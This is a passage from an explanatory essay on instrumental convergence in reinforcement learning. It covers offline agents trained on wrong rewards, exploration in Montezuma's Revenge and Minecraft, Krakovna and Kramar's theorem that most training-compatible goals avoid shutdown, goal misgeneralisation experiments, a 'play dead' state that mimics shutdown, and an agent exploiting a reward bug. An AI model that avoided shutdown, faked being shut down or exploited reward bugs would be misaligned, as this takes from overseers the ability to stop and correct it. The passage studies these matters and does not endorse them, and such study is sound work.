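| Walker, moderately good policy | CQL | 840 | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

In the first row, hoppers trained on any of the three wrong rewards stayed up longer than those trained on the true reward, and they also travelled well. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the recordings scored 44, hoppers trained on the true reward scored 85, and those trained on the wrong rewards scored between 91 and 94.

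Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a bias in the recordings. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assume the worst about situations the recordings don't cover, because the agent can't check. The bias arises because a hopper's recording stops when it falls, so better behaviour leaves longer recordings. A pessimistic agent avoids actions that soon take it beyond the recordings, so it follows the long ones, whatever rewards come with them.

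The effect appears in a small grid where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Any recording that touches lava stops early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely, so the recordings that reach it are in effect the longest. A pessimistic algorithm learns the same policy from each of the three wrong rewards, and that policy reaches the key. An agent that only copies the recorded moves doesn't reach the key.

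The effect depends on both the algorithm and the recordings. CQL, in the last row of the table, is also pessimistic, but its walkers soon fell when trained with wrong rewards. Half-cheetah recordings all have the same length, so they contain no bias towards long ones. On half-cheetah recordings of random actions, CQL scored 31 with the true reward and between −5 and 1 with the wrong ones.

Two features of the experiment make the results look somewhat stronger than they are. First, for the hopper and the walker, the researchers deleted the moments of falling from the recordings before training on wrong rewards. When they deleted the falls but kept the true reward, ATAC changed little on the moderately good hopper recordings, from 808 steps to 840. On the recordings of random actions it rose from 79 to 567, so much of the improvement in the second row comes from deleting the falls. Second,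 they chose the algorithms' settings separately for each wrong reward, using the true score in trial runs, so the true reward had some influence even where the agent never received it.

Li and colleagues note that Shin, Dragan and Brown had observed something similar with another algorithm, which often learned well from zero or random rewards on the same locomotion recordings.

The negated reward is the most useful for comparison with retargetability. The hopper loses a point for every step it stays alive and is penalised for moving forward. If it could learn by trial and error in an environment where falls end the episode, the earlier arithmetic would favour an immediate fall. Trained offline, it stayed up for 998 steps. In terms of the nine outcomes, this is a robot that keeps walking even when falling has the highest reward, so the published condition holds only trivially. But the robot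 had no recorded fall to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have ignored a clear opportunity to end the penalties.

The reward affected how far the hoppers went, although the recordings and the pessimism determined whether they stayed up. In the third row of the table, PSPI kept them up for almost the whole episode with every reward, but they scored 101 with the true reward and only 32, 47 and 31 with zeros, random numbers and negated rewards. A hopper can get about a third of expert performance by staying up and going nowhere, and the score of 31 is close to that. This makes sense for the negated reward, which penalised travelling forward.

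Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated robot arms that press buttons, open doors and move objects. Successful recordings counted as the longer ones, even though a good agent finishes these tasks quickly, because the researchers marked success as a final state in which the arm could stay for ever, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. A preference for long recordings therefore favoured success. With wrong rewards, the two most pessimistic algorithms generally did at least as well as agents that copied the recordings. In the original version of these tasks, every recording lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say that such data would not in general have this length bias.

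Whether convergence comes from retargetable training or from biased recordings matters when someone wants to change the behaviour. A new reward for lying down should make a robot lie down if it had stayed upright because it was rewarded for going somewhere, but may do very little if its recordings only show robots staying upright. Li and colleagues warn that an offline agent can similarly pick up social biases from its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily remove them.

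## What does it say about agents that navigate and explore?

A walking robot can try every direction within seconds, but an exploring agent has to find most outcomes before rewards for them can affect its training. Turner and Tadepalli study this case in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items such as keys and swords. The player earns points only for rare events, such as picking up an item or opening a door, so an agent that starts with random moves almost never earns any.

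### First moves and final screens

At the start of the game, the player stands above a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli's simplified version has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Let A contain only "down" and B the other four. If each first action has its own reward and the agent takes the action with the highest, the ratio is at least four to one in favour of B, as it was for the five-armed bandit.

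The answer can reverse if the reward depends on where the agent ends up rather than on its first action. Suppose the agent dies unless it goes down, death always leads to the same final screen, and going down leaves 99 other final screens within reach. Going down is best in only a fifth of the variants when the reward is attached to first actions, but in 99 out of 100 when it is attached to final screens. Turner and Tadepalli find retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and less useful in practice.

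To study outcomes, they let the agent play for 1,000 steps and reward it only for the last screen. O_leave is the set of final screens that the agent can produce only by leaving the first room, and O_stay contains all the other screens it can reach. For an agent that always reaches a screen with the highest reward, Turner and Tadepalli prove that every orbit has at least n times as many variants that favour O_leave as variants that favour O_stay, where

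n = |O_leave| / |O_stay|, rounded down.

If there were 5,000 screens in O_stay and a million in O_leave, n would be 200.

An agent might also leave the room, come back and wait, and end on a screen it could have reached without leaving. That screen belongs to O_stay, so the probability of finishing on a screen in O_leave is a lower bound on the probability that the agent left the room. Turner and Tadepalli also prove this, and conclude that perfect optimisers tend to leave.

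They don't calculate n, but they give a "semi-formal" argument that it is very large, since an agent that leaves can finish with more combinations of points, items and rooms on the screen. The first level has 24 rooms, so this is hard to doubt. The result is less informative about training, because a perfect optimiser would have to search through all sequences of 1,000 moves, and most of the rewards in each orbit are scrambled.

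### Key or sword

Turner and Tadepalli also permute the weights of the four kinds of item, rewarding the agent only for what it holds at the end. If the agent stays in the first room, it can finish with the key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can also finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. For a perfect optimiser, they derive a three-to-one ratio in favour of leaving.

A learning algorithm's ratio depends on what it finds. There are 24 ways to assign four different positive weights to the four kinds of item. The table assumes that a learner ends the game with the most valuable inventory it has found, or stays in the first room if it finds no items.

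| Inventories that training finds | Variants that stay | Variants that leave |
|---|---|---|
| No items | 24 | 0 |
| The key or the sword, but not both at once | 12 | 12 |
| Any one of the four items, but only one at a time | 6 | 18 |
| The key, the sword, or both together | 0 | 24 |

The first row describes DQN, the deep Q-network of 2015, which combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned many Atari games from the screen. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* in published tests, so it never picked up the first key. The agent needs that key to leave the first room, which contains no other items. Turner and Tadepalli infer that changing the item weights would not have changed any reward DQN received in training, so its policy would have been the same for every variant. The inference seems sound if the agent is rewarded only for collecting items, but a small bonus for approaching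 the key could have given DQN something to learn from.

Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. They argue that if training produces a policy that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the weights on the key and the sword makes the agent go to the sword, so the algorithm is simply retargetable. But this guarantees only that at least as many variants leave as stay. Half of the variants could keep the agent in the first room, as in the second row, which is a weak form of convergence.

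The list of inventories for the extra rooms also includes one with both a sword and a key. If the agent can finish with both, and both have positive weights, it always does better than with the key alone. Every variant then favours leaving, so the condition holds trivially, without exchanging the weights.

Whether the agent can carry both the sword and a key depends on how much time it has. Opening a door uses up a key, but *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on exploring by tree search, notes that the key in the first room reappears after a delay, so an agent could fetch the sword and come back for another key. Even an agent that values only keys may have a reason to leave the first room, because Turner and Tadepalli's reward counts how many keys it holds. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that the first level has four keys and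 that a player must save two of them until near the end to finish it.

When the agent can keep only one item, convergence depends on how many variants favour each one, but if it can collect several, leaving is best for every set of positive weights. Many goals in arguments about instrumental convergence resemble the second case, since an agent rarely has to give up one resource to hold another.

Turner and Tadepalli state the three-to-one result for all weights, but the conclusion of their proof covers only positive ones. If all four weights are negative, the best inventory is an empty one, which the agent can have without leaving the first room. Their perfect optimiser would usually leave anyway, because they define it to choose at random among all the best final screens, and most screens with an empty inventory can only be reached by leaving. An ordinary learning algorithm doesn't have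 this rule, and they note that policies trained without a reward signal tend to stay in the first room.

### Does better exploration mean more convergence?

Turner and Tadepalli credit the Go-Explore algorithm with solving the game. It records the situations it has reached, returns to them and explores from there. Turner and Tadepalli think it would "probably" explore well with item rewards, and that it is therefore more retargetable than DQN. They also speculate, more broadly, that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another.

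They also compare two places to put the reward. If only the starting state is rewarded, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay there. If the reward is moved to the end of the game, an algorithm that explores poorly never finds it, while one that explores well learns to finish the game. Only the algorithm that explores well responds to the change. The Q-learner with a trillion actions has the same problem, except that it has to find one rare action instead of a long sequence of moves.

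Some versions of Go-Explore already contain knowledge of what is useful, so it would not be a clean test of the idea. *TopoExplore* (2026), which uses Go-Explore as a baseline, describes hand-chosen settings for *Montezuma's Revenge*. The algorithm groups situations by level, room, keys and approximate position. In choosing where to explore next, it gives a term for neighbouring situations with more keys a weight of 10, compared with 0.3 for horizontal neighbours and 0.1 for vertical ones. It also divides a situation's weight by ten for each level the situation is behind the furthest one reached. If we ran this version with many different rewards and it always collected keys, the settings could explain the result, much as a survival bonus could explain why hoppers stay upright.

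The DQN result is more than ten years old, but exploration in this game is still difficult for many methods. One approach, intrinsic motivation, gives the agent extra reward for encountering or learning something new. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most such methods fail to score. Its own method made progress within 20 million steps, while an older one, random network distillation, needed 50 million. A third method, which the researchers reimplemented, had earned nothing after 50 million steps. So rewards for distant items would still not affect many reinforcement-learning agents.

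An agent that explores well can find a source of reward that keeps it from exploring further. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* describes a bug in a room with a rolling skull. If the agent jumps from a rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, it loses the key but receives a reward. It can then return to the first room, wait for the key to reappear and repeat this forever without finishing the level. The researchers had to detect the bug and replace any copy of the agent that had triggered it. An agent that explored less well might never have found the bug. More exploration gives an agent more outcomes to choose from, but the new outcomes don't always lie further along the same path.

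### Rooms that different routes share

Counting variants shows how often agents leave the first room, but not which other states they have in common. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* makes it possible to work out some of these from the map. To finish the first level, a player has to visit at least 15 of the 24 rooms and collect at least three of the four keys. Any two policies that finish it must therefore share at least

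15 + 15 − 24 = 6 rooms,

and at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 keys. This is true whatever the policies do on later levels. If two rewards have their best outcomes on level two or beyond, and training succeeds for both, the two agents will overlap at least this much.

For three policies, the same calculation doesn't guarantee a room that all three visit. Each can skip nine rooms, so every one of the 24 rooms could be skipped by at least one policy. The map does guarantee shared rooms, because all players start in the same room and finish the level in the same room. To find states that many agents share, we need to know where the doors are as well as how many rooms each agent visits.

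The grid with a small room of 6 cells and a large room of 18 is a simple case with many goals. There are 24 × 23 = 552 ways to choose a start and a different goal. In 216 of them, the two cells are in different rooms, so 39% of all journeys go through the gap in the wall, which is a bottleneck, a place that many routes have to use. For journeys that start in the small room, the share is 18 out of 23, or 78%.

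Turner links bottlenecks to the difficulty of exploration. If most goals require the same few preparatory steps, an agent that moves at random will rarely complete them. The states that would make trained agents most alike can therefore be the hardest to find during training.

Engineers can give the agent the bottlenecks in advance. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, with 100 points for taking the key and 300 for opening a door. Its abstract map records only whether the agent has the key and whether it is at one of three ladders or the right-hand door. The agent learns options, which are reusable skills such as going to a particular ladder, and a planner combines them. If such an agent visited the same ladder under different rewards, it would be partly because its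 designers had marked the ladder as important.

### Distant places in Minecraft

Turner's 2021 post applies the idea to *Minecraft*, a game in which players explore a huge, randomly generated world made of blocks. Suppose we train several agents, rewarding each for ending up in a different region within a million blocks of the start. Turner expects poorly trained agents to wander near the start whatever their reward, but he predicts that better training will make agents converge more on common habits. Most regions are far away, so better-trained agents might tame a horse or enter the Nether, a dangerous second world where travelling one block counts as eight in the ordinary world.

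A rough calculation shows when the Nether becomes a shared state. Let v be the agent's speed, d the distance to the target and t the time needed to get into the Nether. The detour is faster if

t + d/(8v) < d/v, which means d > 8vt/7.

These estimates assume the agent walks 258 blocks a minute, and they ignore terrain, danger and the second portal it needs to get out. If the agent takes 102 minutes to enter the Nether, the detour saves time only for targets more than about 30,000 blocks away. In a one-hour episode it can walk at most 15,480 blocks, so the detour can't help. If it learns to enter the Nether in ten minutes, the detour is faster for targets more than about 2,900 blocks away, and the agent can reach targets up to 103,200 blocks away within the hour. The Nether route is then faster for more than 99.9% of the area it can reach.

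This supports Turner's prediction for rewards that are spread over the whole map. If every target were within 2,000 blocks of the start, the same improvement in skill would not lead any agent to enter the Nether. A longer episode can have the same effect as better training. With ten hours instead of one, even the agent that needs 102 minutes to enter the Nether would use it for most distant targets.

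Turner warns that his theorems don't formally cover the *Minecraft* example. They apply if the agent sees the full state and the reward depends on that state, or if the agent sees only part of the state and the reward depends on its history of observations. In *Minecraft*, the agent sees only part of the world, but the reward depends on its actual location.

### What current agents reach

The game's tools are another source of shared states. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. If we reward one agent for making a diamond sword and another for making a diamond helmet, both will normally hold an iron pickaxe at some point. An agent that finds diamonds in a chest can skip this step, so the iron pickaxe is a bottleneck to the extent that such shortcuts are rare.

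Reinforcement learning can now get through this sequence. Shibu (2025), in *Google’s AI Is Getting Really Good at Minecraft*, describes Dreamer, a Google DeepMind system that learned to collect diamonds without recordings of human players. It played for nine days, and the researchers gave it a new world every 30 minutes. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the game. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Dreamer 4 takes a task as input and trains on 20 tasks, so people can redirect it by naming a different one. In the diamond test, a fixed sequence of prompts guides it through the steps, so the test can't show whether a reward for diamonds alone would have made it seek iron.

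Many newer agents are language models that write short programs to control a player. People redirect them by changing the instructions instead of retraining them, so results from these agents don't test the condition on training. The results do show how much depends on exploration. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same tools. In one version, the tools have information only about blocks that the agent has touched or that were in its line of sight. In the other, as in many existing *Minecraft* systems, they also have information about nearby ore hidden behind rock.

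The agents had an hour of game time to get as far as they could towards opening a portal to the End, the game's final area. Each model played five times in each of ten worlds. With limited sight, three mid-sized models made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs but found a diamond in only 32% to 40%. When their tools let them see through rock, the same models found one in 76% to 94%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model, never entered the Nether with limited sight, but did so in 52% of runs when it could see through rock.

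Yi and colleagues also divided the task into eleven stages and gave one of the mid-sized models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, what it needed at the start of each. In the five stages that did not require finding anything hidden, the model succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with limited sight and 149 of 150 without the limit. In the five where it had to find iron, diamonds, obsidian, a fortress or the End portal, it succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts with limited sight and 125 of 150 without. The remaining stage was mainly a fight, and the model usually died. The model often failed to find things, but it could do most of what came after finding them. With limited sight, agents with different goals beyond the Nether would share the iron pickaxe as an intermediate state, but not the Nether, because none of them would reach it.

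In another test, the agents had to collect as many different kinds of item as possible. For all but the weakest model, surface items made up 63% to 79% of the kinds they obtained with limited sight. An agent rewarded for one of these kinds, chosen at random, would usually not need to search underground. The tool sequence produces strong convergence among goals that need diamonds, but many goals in *Minecraft* don't need them.

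Another system has completed the whole sequence. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four language-model agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, which lives in the End. The agents lit a portal to the Nether after 1 hour and 42 minutes, opened the End portal after about 13 hours, and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* mentions two earlier dragon kills by community projects with different setups. The software in the Gemini experiment gave the agents information that a human player can't see, and Exame's *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026) notes that a single run can't show how often the team would succeed. Because the agents had only one goal, the experiment also can't show that agents with different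 goals reach the same states. It does show that some agents can now reach the later shared states, including the Nether.

The agents died 605 times on the way, sometimes deliberately. A dead player in *Minecraft* returns to its bed, so jumping into the void was a quick way out of the End. At one point all four agents did this within six minutes so that the game would reset a stuck dragon. Staying alive is a shared state when death closes off other outcomes, but here death helped the agents reach them. Death can also be useful in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game, where the player can use it to move to the left edge of the screen. After a death, *TopoExplore* therefore lets the episode continue in *Pitfall!*, although it ends the episode in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

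## Do trained agents keep the shared behaviour in situations they never met?

Once training ends, the reward no longer changes the policy, and the agent may meet situations that its training never covered. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend the counting argument to this case in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Earlier versions of the argument counted rewards that engineers might write, whereas Krakovna and Kramar count the goals that fit what the trained agent already does and ask how many of them would make it avoid shutdown in a new situation.

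### Goals that fit the training

They call a reward function a training-compatible goal if the trained agent's behaviour on the training states is optimal for it. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level from left to right to reach a coin. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit everything the agent did in training. The two goals require different behaviour only if the coin is moved elsewhere.

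In the shutdown setting, the agent is in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, always taking it to a terminal state that it also never visited in training. All other actions keep it running. The agent collects the terminal state's reward once and nothing after that, and no state has a negative reward.

Suppose we swap the rewards that a training-compatible goal assigns to two states the agent never visited in training. The reward from its training episodes stays the same, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is also compatible with training.

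This step works only if the swap doesn't raise the reward of any state that the agent could have reached from its training states, which they don't mention. For example, an agent might always walk past a closed door in training to collect a reward of 10 at the end of a corridor. If a swap gives the unvisited room behind the door a reward of 100, walking past the door is no longer optimal, so the swapped goal no longer fits the agent's training behaviour. CoinRun meets the condition because the agent can't move the coin, so it can't get from a level with the coin at the end to one with the coin in the middle.

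### Why most of these goals avoid shutdown

A running agent can collect the same reward many times. Call a state revisitable if some policy reaches it from the new situation and then keeps returning to it with certainty. Its discounted visit count is

V = γ^(t₁ − 1) + γ^(t₂ − 1) + γ^(t₃ − 1) + …

where γ is the discount factor and t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on are the steps at which the agent is in the state. If chance affects the timing, V is the average of this sum. The terminal state has a count of exactly 1, because the agent enters it at step 1 and never again.

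For example, suppose the agent first reaches a state at step 10 and can return every 2 steps. The count is γ⁹ + γ¹¹ + γ¹³ + …, which equals γ⁹/(1 − γ²). This is about 2.0 for γ = 0.9 and 0.37 for γ = 0.8. The theorem uses only states with a count above 1, so this state qualifies at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.8. The cutoff is about γ = 0.86.

Let q be the reward of the terminal state and r the reward of a revisitable state with V > 1. If shutdown is optimal, q must be at least rV, since the agent could have collected rV by staying on. So q is greater than r (unless both are zero, when the two options tie). Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth r and revisiting worth at least qV, which is more, so the agent then avoids shutdown.

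If n revisitable states pass the threshold, there are n such swaps. Each moves the high reward q to a different state, so no two swaps produce the same goal. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem for n permutations then applies. In every orbit, at least n goals avoid shutdown for each goal that favours it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, excluding ties. This guaranteed share is only half with one such state, but 90% with 9 states and 99% with 99 states. As γ approaches 1, every revisitable state passes the threshold.

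The true share can be higher than the guaranteed 50%. Suppose the rewards of the state with a count of 2.04 and the terminal state are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and all other rewards are zero. Shutdown is optimal only if its reward is more than 2.04 times the other one, which happens about 25% of the time, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 75%.

### The assumptions that matter most

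Krakovna and Kramar assume that the states and actions are finite, rewards are nonnegative, the discount factor is high, and no training state is reachable from the new situation. They also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set. They would like future work to relax these assumptions.

The assumption that no routes lead from new states back to training states seems to be only a convenience. If such routes exist, we can count only the revisitable states that the agent didn't visit in training, and the inequalities still hold, because nonnegative rewards in training states can only add to the value of staying on. Routes from training states to new ones cause the problem with the closed door.

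The treatment of rewards matters more. With negative rewards, an agent may prefer to shut down to avoid further losses, like the simulated walkers that score higher by falling early. It also matters that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. In the Pac-Man example, the agent stays in a final state and collects its reward again at every step. If shutdown worked that way, its visit count at γ = 0.9 would be 10. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 5 and the state with a count of 2.04 has a reward of 4. Shutdown is then worth 50 and revisiting the other state is worth 8.2. Swapping the two rewards changes these values to 40 and 10.2, so the agent still shuts down.

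The random draw turns a count of goals into a prediction about an agent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a uniform draw from the compatible set treats all the unvisited states in the argument alike, so behaviour favoured by a majority of each orbit is also probable. Any other distribution that treats those states alike would give the same result. But a network that generalises responds to unvisited states according to how they resemble visited ones, so it doesn't treat them all alike.

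Suppose the right-hand end of a new CoinRun level has a pit that shuts the agent down, and the level has 99 other places where the agent could stay. If all 99 pass the threshold, at least 99% of compatible goals avoid the pit. But an agent that has learned to run right will fall into it every time.

### Coins and cheese in the wrong place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that generalised in this way. Goal misgeneralisation means an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward was for. The agents were neural networks that played a simple video game, using the screen image as input. The game generated a new level each time, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The researchers then changed one feature of the levels.

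| Game | Training | Test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, often missing the coin |
| First maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Second maze | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
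| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

(The 89% comes from 102 runs and excludes those in which the agent had to cross the red line to get to the gem.)

In CoinRun, the agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies. They missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they weren't completely indifferent to it. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test, and increasing that share reduced the misses further. This fits the idea of training-compatible goals, because running to the end without the coin earns nothing in those levels, so the goal of reaching the end no longer fits the training.

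The first maze fits the idea less well. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and trained each agent with a larger region than the last. Going straight to the corner was no longer the right policy in training, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A mixed goal, such as going to the region and then looking for cheese, would still have worked in training. The maze is based on an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds it with a fixed size and randomly placed blocks.

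Langosco and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the CoinRun agent. The agent was trained with PPO, which trains an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. On 950 images from different parts of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent acting on it should have stopped there or come back. The actor went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value being near the wall, but neither had learned the value of the coin.

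### Do networks have goals of this kind?

When Krakovna shared the theorem online, Turner objected that its assumptions don't describe trained networks. Building on his essay about reward, he argued that it is misleading to say a network learns a reward function and then maximises it, and that this doesn't match what researchers observe. He cited the disagreement between actor and critic as evidence.

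He also used a maze agent to argue against the random draw. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. Compatible goals can assign any rewards to mazes outside the training set, so most have nothing to do with cheese or that corner. Yet the agent tended to go to the top right and look for cheese. Turner had expected this because he thought the agent would come to pursue obvious correlates of its past rewards.

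A rough calculation shows that drawing rewards at random predicts the trained agent's behaviour badly. Suppose a new maze has 64 open cells, each with an independent random reward, and the agent goes to the cell with the highest reward. The chance that it goes to the corner is 1 in 64, and the chance that it does so in all of ten new mazes is about 1 in 10¹⁸. An agent trained with the cheese in the corner routinely goes to the corner in all ten.

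Krakovna agreed that learning a goal from the compatible set is a strong assumption that might not hold, and said that the result wasn't meant for language models. She also agreed that the set can't generally predict what a network will do in a new situation, but claimed that it can still predict a tendency to seek power. Pursuing correlates of past rewards seemed to her like having a training-compatible goal in a broader sense, and she expected agents that do this to seek power too, because power correlates with so many rewards.

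Another participant in the discussion argued that a policy can be optimal for some reward function even if nothing inside the network represents that function and the critic's estimate doesn't match it. Turner replied that we can nearly always find a reward function that fits past behaviour, and that the test is whether the assumption predicts behaviour in advance. He granted that the theorem would predict power-seeking if its assumptions were true.

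Turner's criticism of the random draw seems decisive for agents like these. Krakovna's broader claim may still be right, but the n/(n + 1) bound no longer supports it. An agent that pursues correlates of past rewards avoids shutdown if those correlates lead away from it, but they can also lead straight to shutdown, as with the pit at the end of the CoinRun level. None of the games offered a shutdown action, so the experiments test how agents generalise but not whether they avoid shutdown.

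More recent evidence separates the assumption of a learned goal from that of a random draw. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach one object, such as a red cross. The 12 kinds of object combined three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then a second. The researchers then put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, some with a colour or shape that no agent had met in training, and ran 100 episodes per pair.

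If an agent has something like a stable goal, a single score for each object should predict its choices. Brown and Young fitted such scores on three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of cases, the object with the higher score was the one the agent chose more often. Training did not require consistent choices between objects, because each training maze contained only one.

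The preferences were far from random, though, as agents tended to choose objects that shared features with those they had trained on. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although colour mattered more in Langosco and colleagues' second maze. A simple simulation of how training changes the value of each feature predicted the choices well, using one set of 57 parameters for 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Its predictions also generalised from agents trained on one object to agents trained on two. Brown and Young used one type of network, one algorithm and one random seed per agent, so the ranking of features may not hold elsewhere. For these agents, a goal describes behaviour in new mazes fairly well, but drawing that goal at random would discard most of the information in the training history.

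### When the new situation is only slightly new

The shutdown theorem concerns a situation cut off from everything in training. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which an agent that doesn't resist shutdown moves to an environment similar to its old one.

Their first result is about nearly optimal agents with a known reward function. They measure how far apart two states are by comparing the rewards of each action and the states it leads to, then the states those lead to, and so on. If every policy within ε of optimal shuts down within N steps on average in one environment, then every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average in any sufficiently similar environment, provided that no other state closely resembles shutdown.

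The proviso is necessary because an agent could "play dead". A state could look almost exactly like shutdown but let the agent choose an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving at each step. The agent would stay there for about 1,000 steps on average and then resume what it was doing. Gunter and colleagues prove that adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, and that afterwards no nearly optimal policy ever shuts down.

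The construction is a little less alarming than it sounds, because it redirects every route to shutdown into the imitation, so the agent cannot actually shut down. If the old routes stayed open, the agent would lose very little reward by choosing real shutdown, and some nearly optimal policies would still choose it.

The second result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model that is no longer being trained. Here a state is a point in the space where the model represents its input, along with facts about the world that the model can't observe. Gunter and colleagues bound how fast the probability of shutting down can fall, assuming that small movements in this space cause only small changes in the model's output. This result doesn't require a reward function, so it avoids the question of which goal the model has learned.

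Gunter and colleagues warn that the permitted changes may be too small to matter in practice. They also note that an agent may resist for a while and still count as safe if it shuts down eventually. Under the first definition, we could make any environment safe by giving every step a 1 in 1,000 chance of forced shutdown, which limits the average time to shutdown to 1,000 steps whatever the agent does. The first result also doesn't address goal misgeneralisation, because it assumes we know the reward function for which the agent is nearly optimal. For the CoinRun agent, the reward for reaching the coin would be the wrong function to use.

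### Collecting keys that open nothing

In the fourth game, getting a key is a clear example of an intermediate goal. The agent earns a reward only for opening a chest, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes they also tried to reach the keys in their own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. This earned nothing and wasted time. If a detour for spare keys delayed the last chest by 40 steps, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would lose about a third of that chest's value.

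Before the test, nobody could tell from the agents' behaviour whether they collected keys to open chests or had learned to seek keys for themselves. This distinction matters for every shared state, because an agent that passes through a state only to reach a reward should stop going there when it no longer helps, while an agent that has learned to seek the state itself will continue. Similarly, an agent that stays on only to finish a task has no reason to resist shutdown once the task is done, but an agent that has learned to stay on as an end in itself does.

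The counting argument may help to explain why agents come to seek such states for their own sake. If a state is useful for many rewards, agents will often visit it in training shortly before they get a reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to seek keys partly because they picked up keys more often than they opened chests, and picking up keys went along with reward in training. Brown and Young found that such habits can persist after they stop being useful. Agents later trained on a second object still valued features of the first, even if the second object had none of them.

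### Rewards that pay for the means

The reward in keys and chests was correct, but the agents still learned to seek the means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how the same result can arise when the reward function itself rewards the means. This happens easily when developers learn a reward from human choices. A person who compares two short clips of an agent will often prefer the one that ends closer to the goal. A common method assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards it contains, so it treats being close to the goal as rewarding in itself.

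Marklund and colleagues show how bad this can be with a three-state example. The agent gets no reward in a waiting area, where it has a small chance at each step of moving to an intermediate state. In the intermediate state, it gets a reward of −1 per step and can either stay or go to the goal. The goal gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the waiting area.

The table shows this calculation for a goal worth 100 points and a 1% chance of leaving the waiting area, so a round trip takes 102 steps on average. The last two columns give the average reward per step for two policies.

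| Reward function | Waiting area | Intermediate state | Goal | Always stay at the intermediate state | Keep making round trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 | −1 | 0.97 |
| A small reward for the means | 0 | 5 | 100 | 5 | 1.03 |
| Learned from human choices | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 97.1 | 1.92 |

Under the true reward, the agent should keep making round trips. If the reward function gives 5 points for the intermediate state, the agent gets more reward by staying there forever, although this is the worst thing it can do under the true reward. Any value above about 0.99 points, roughly 1% of the reward for the goal, is enough to make staying the better choice.

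The last row assumes that people judge each move by the reward they see plus the future reward they expect from the state it leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that the common method learns this expected future reward, up to a constant, if it has unlimited comparisons of single moves and those comparisons link all the states. The intermediate state is one step from the goal, so its learned reward is almost as high as the goal's.

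They also prove that mixing even a little expected future reward into the true reward has this effect, if the reward at the goal is large enough and the wait is long enough. The proof covers only the three-state example. They think other environments are at risk if the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some state that is valuable only as a step towards them is easy to revisit.

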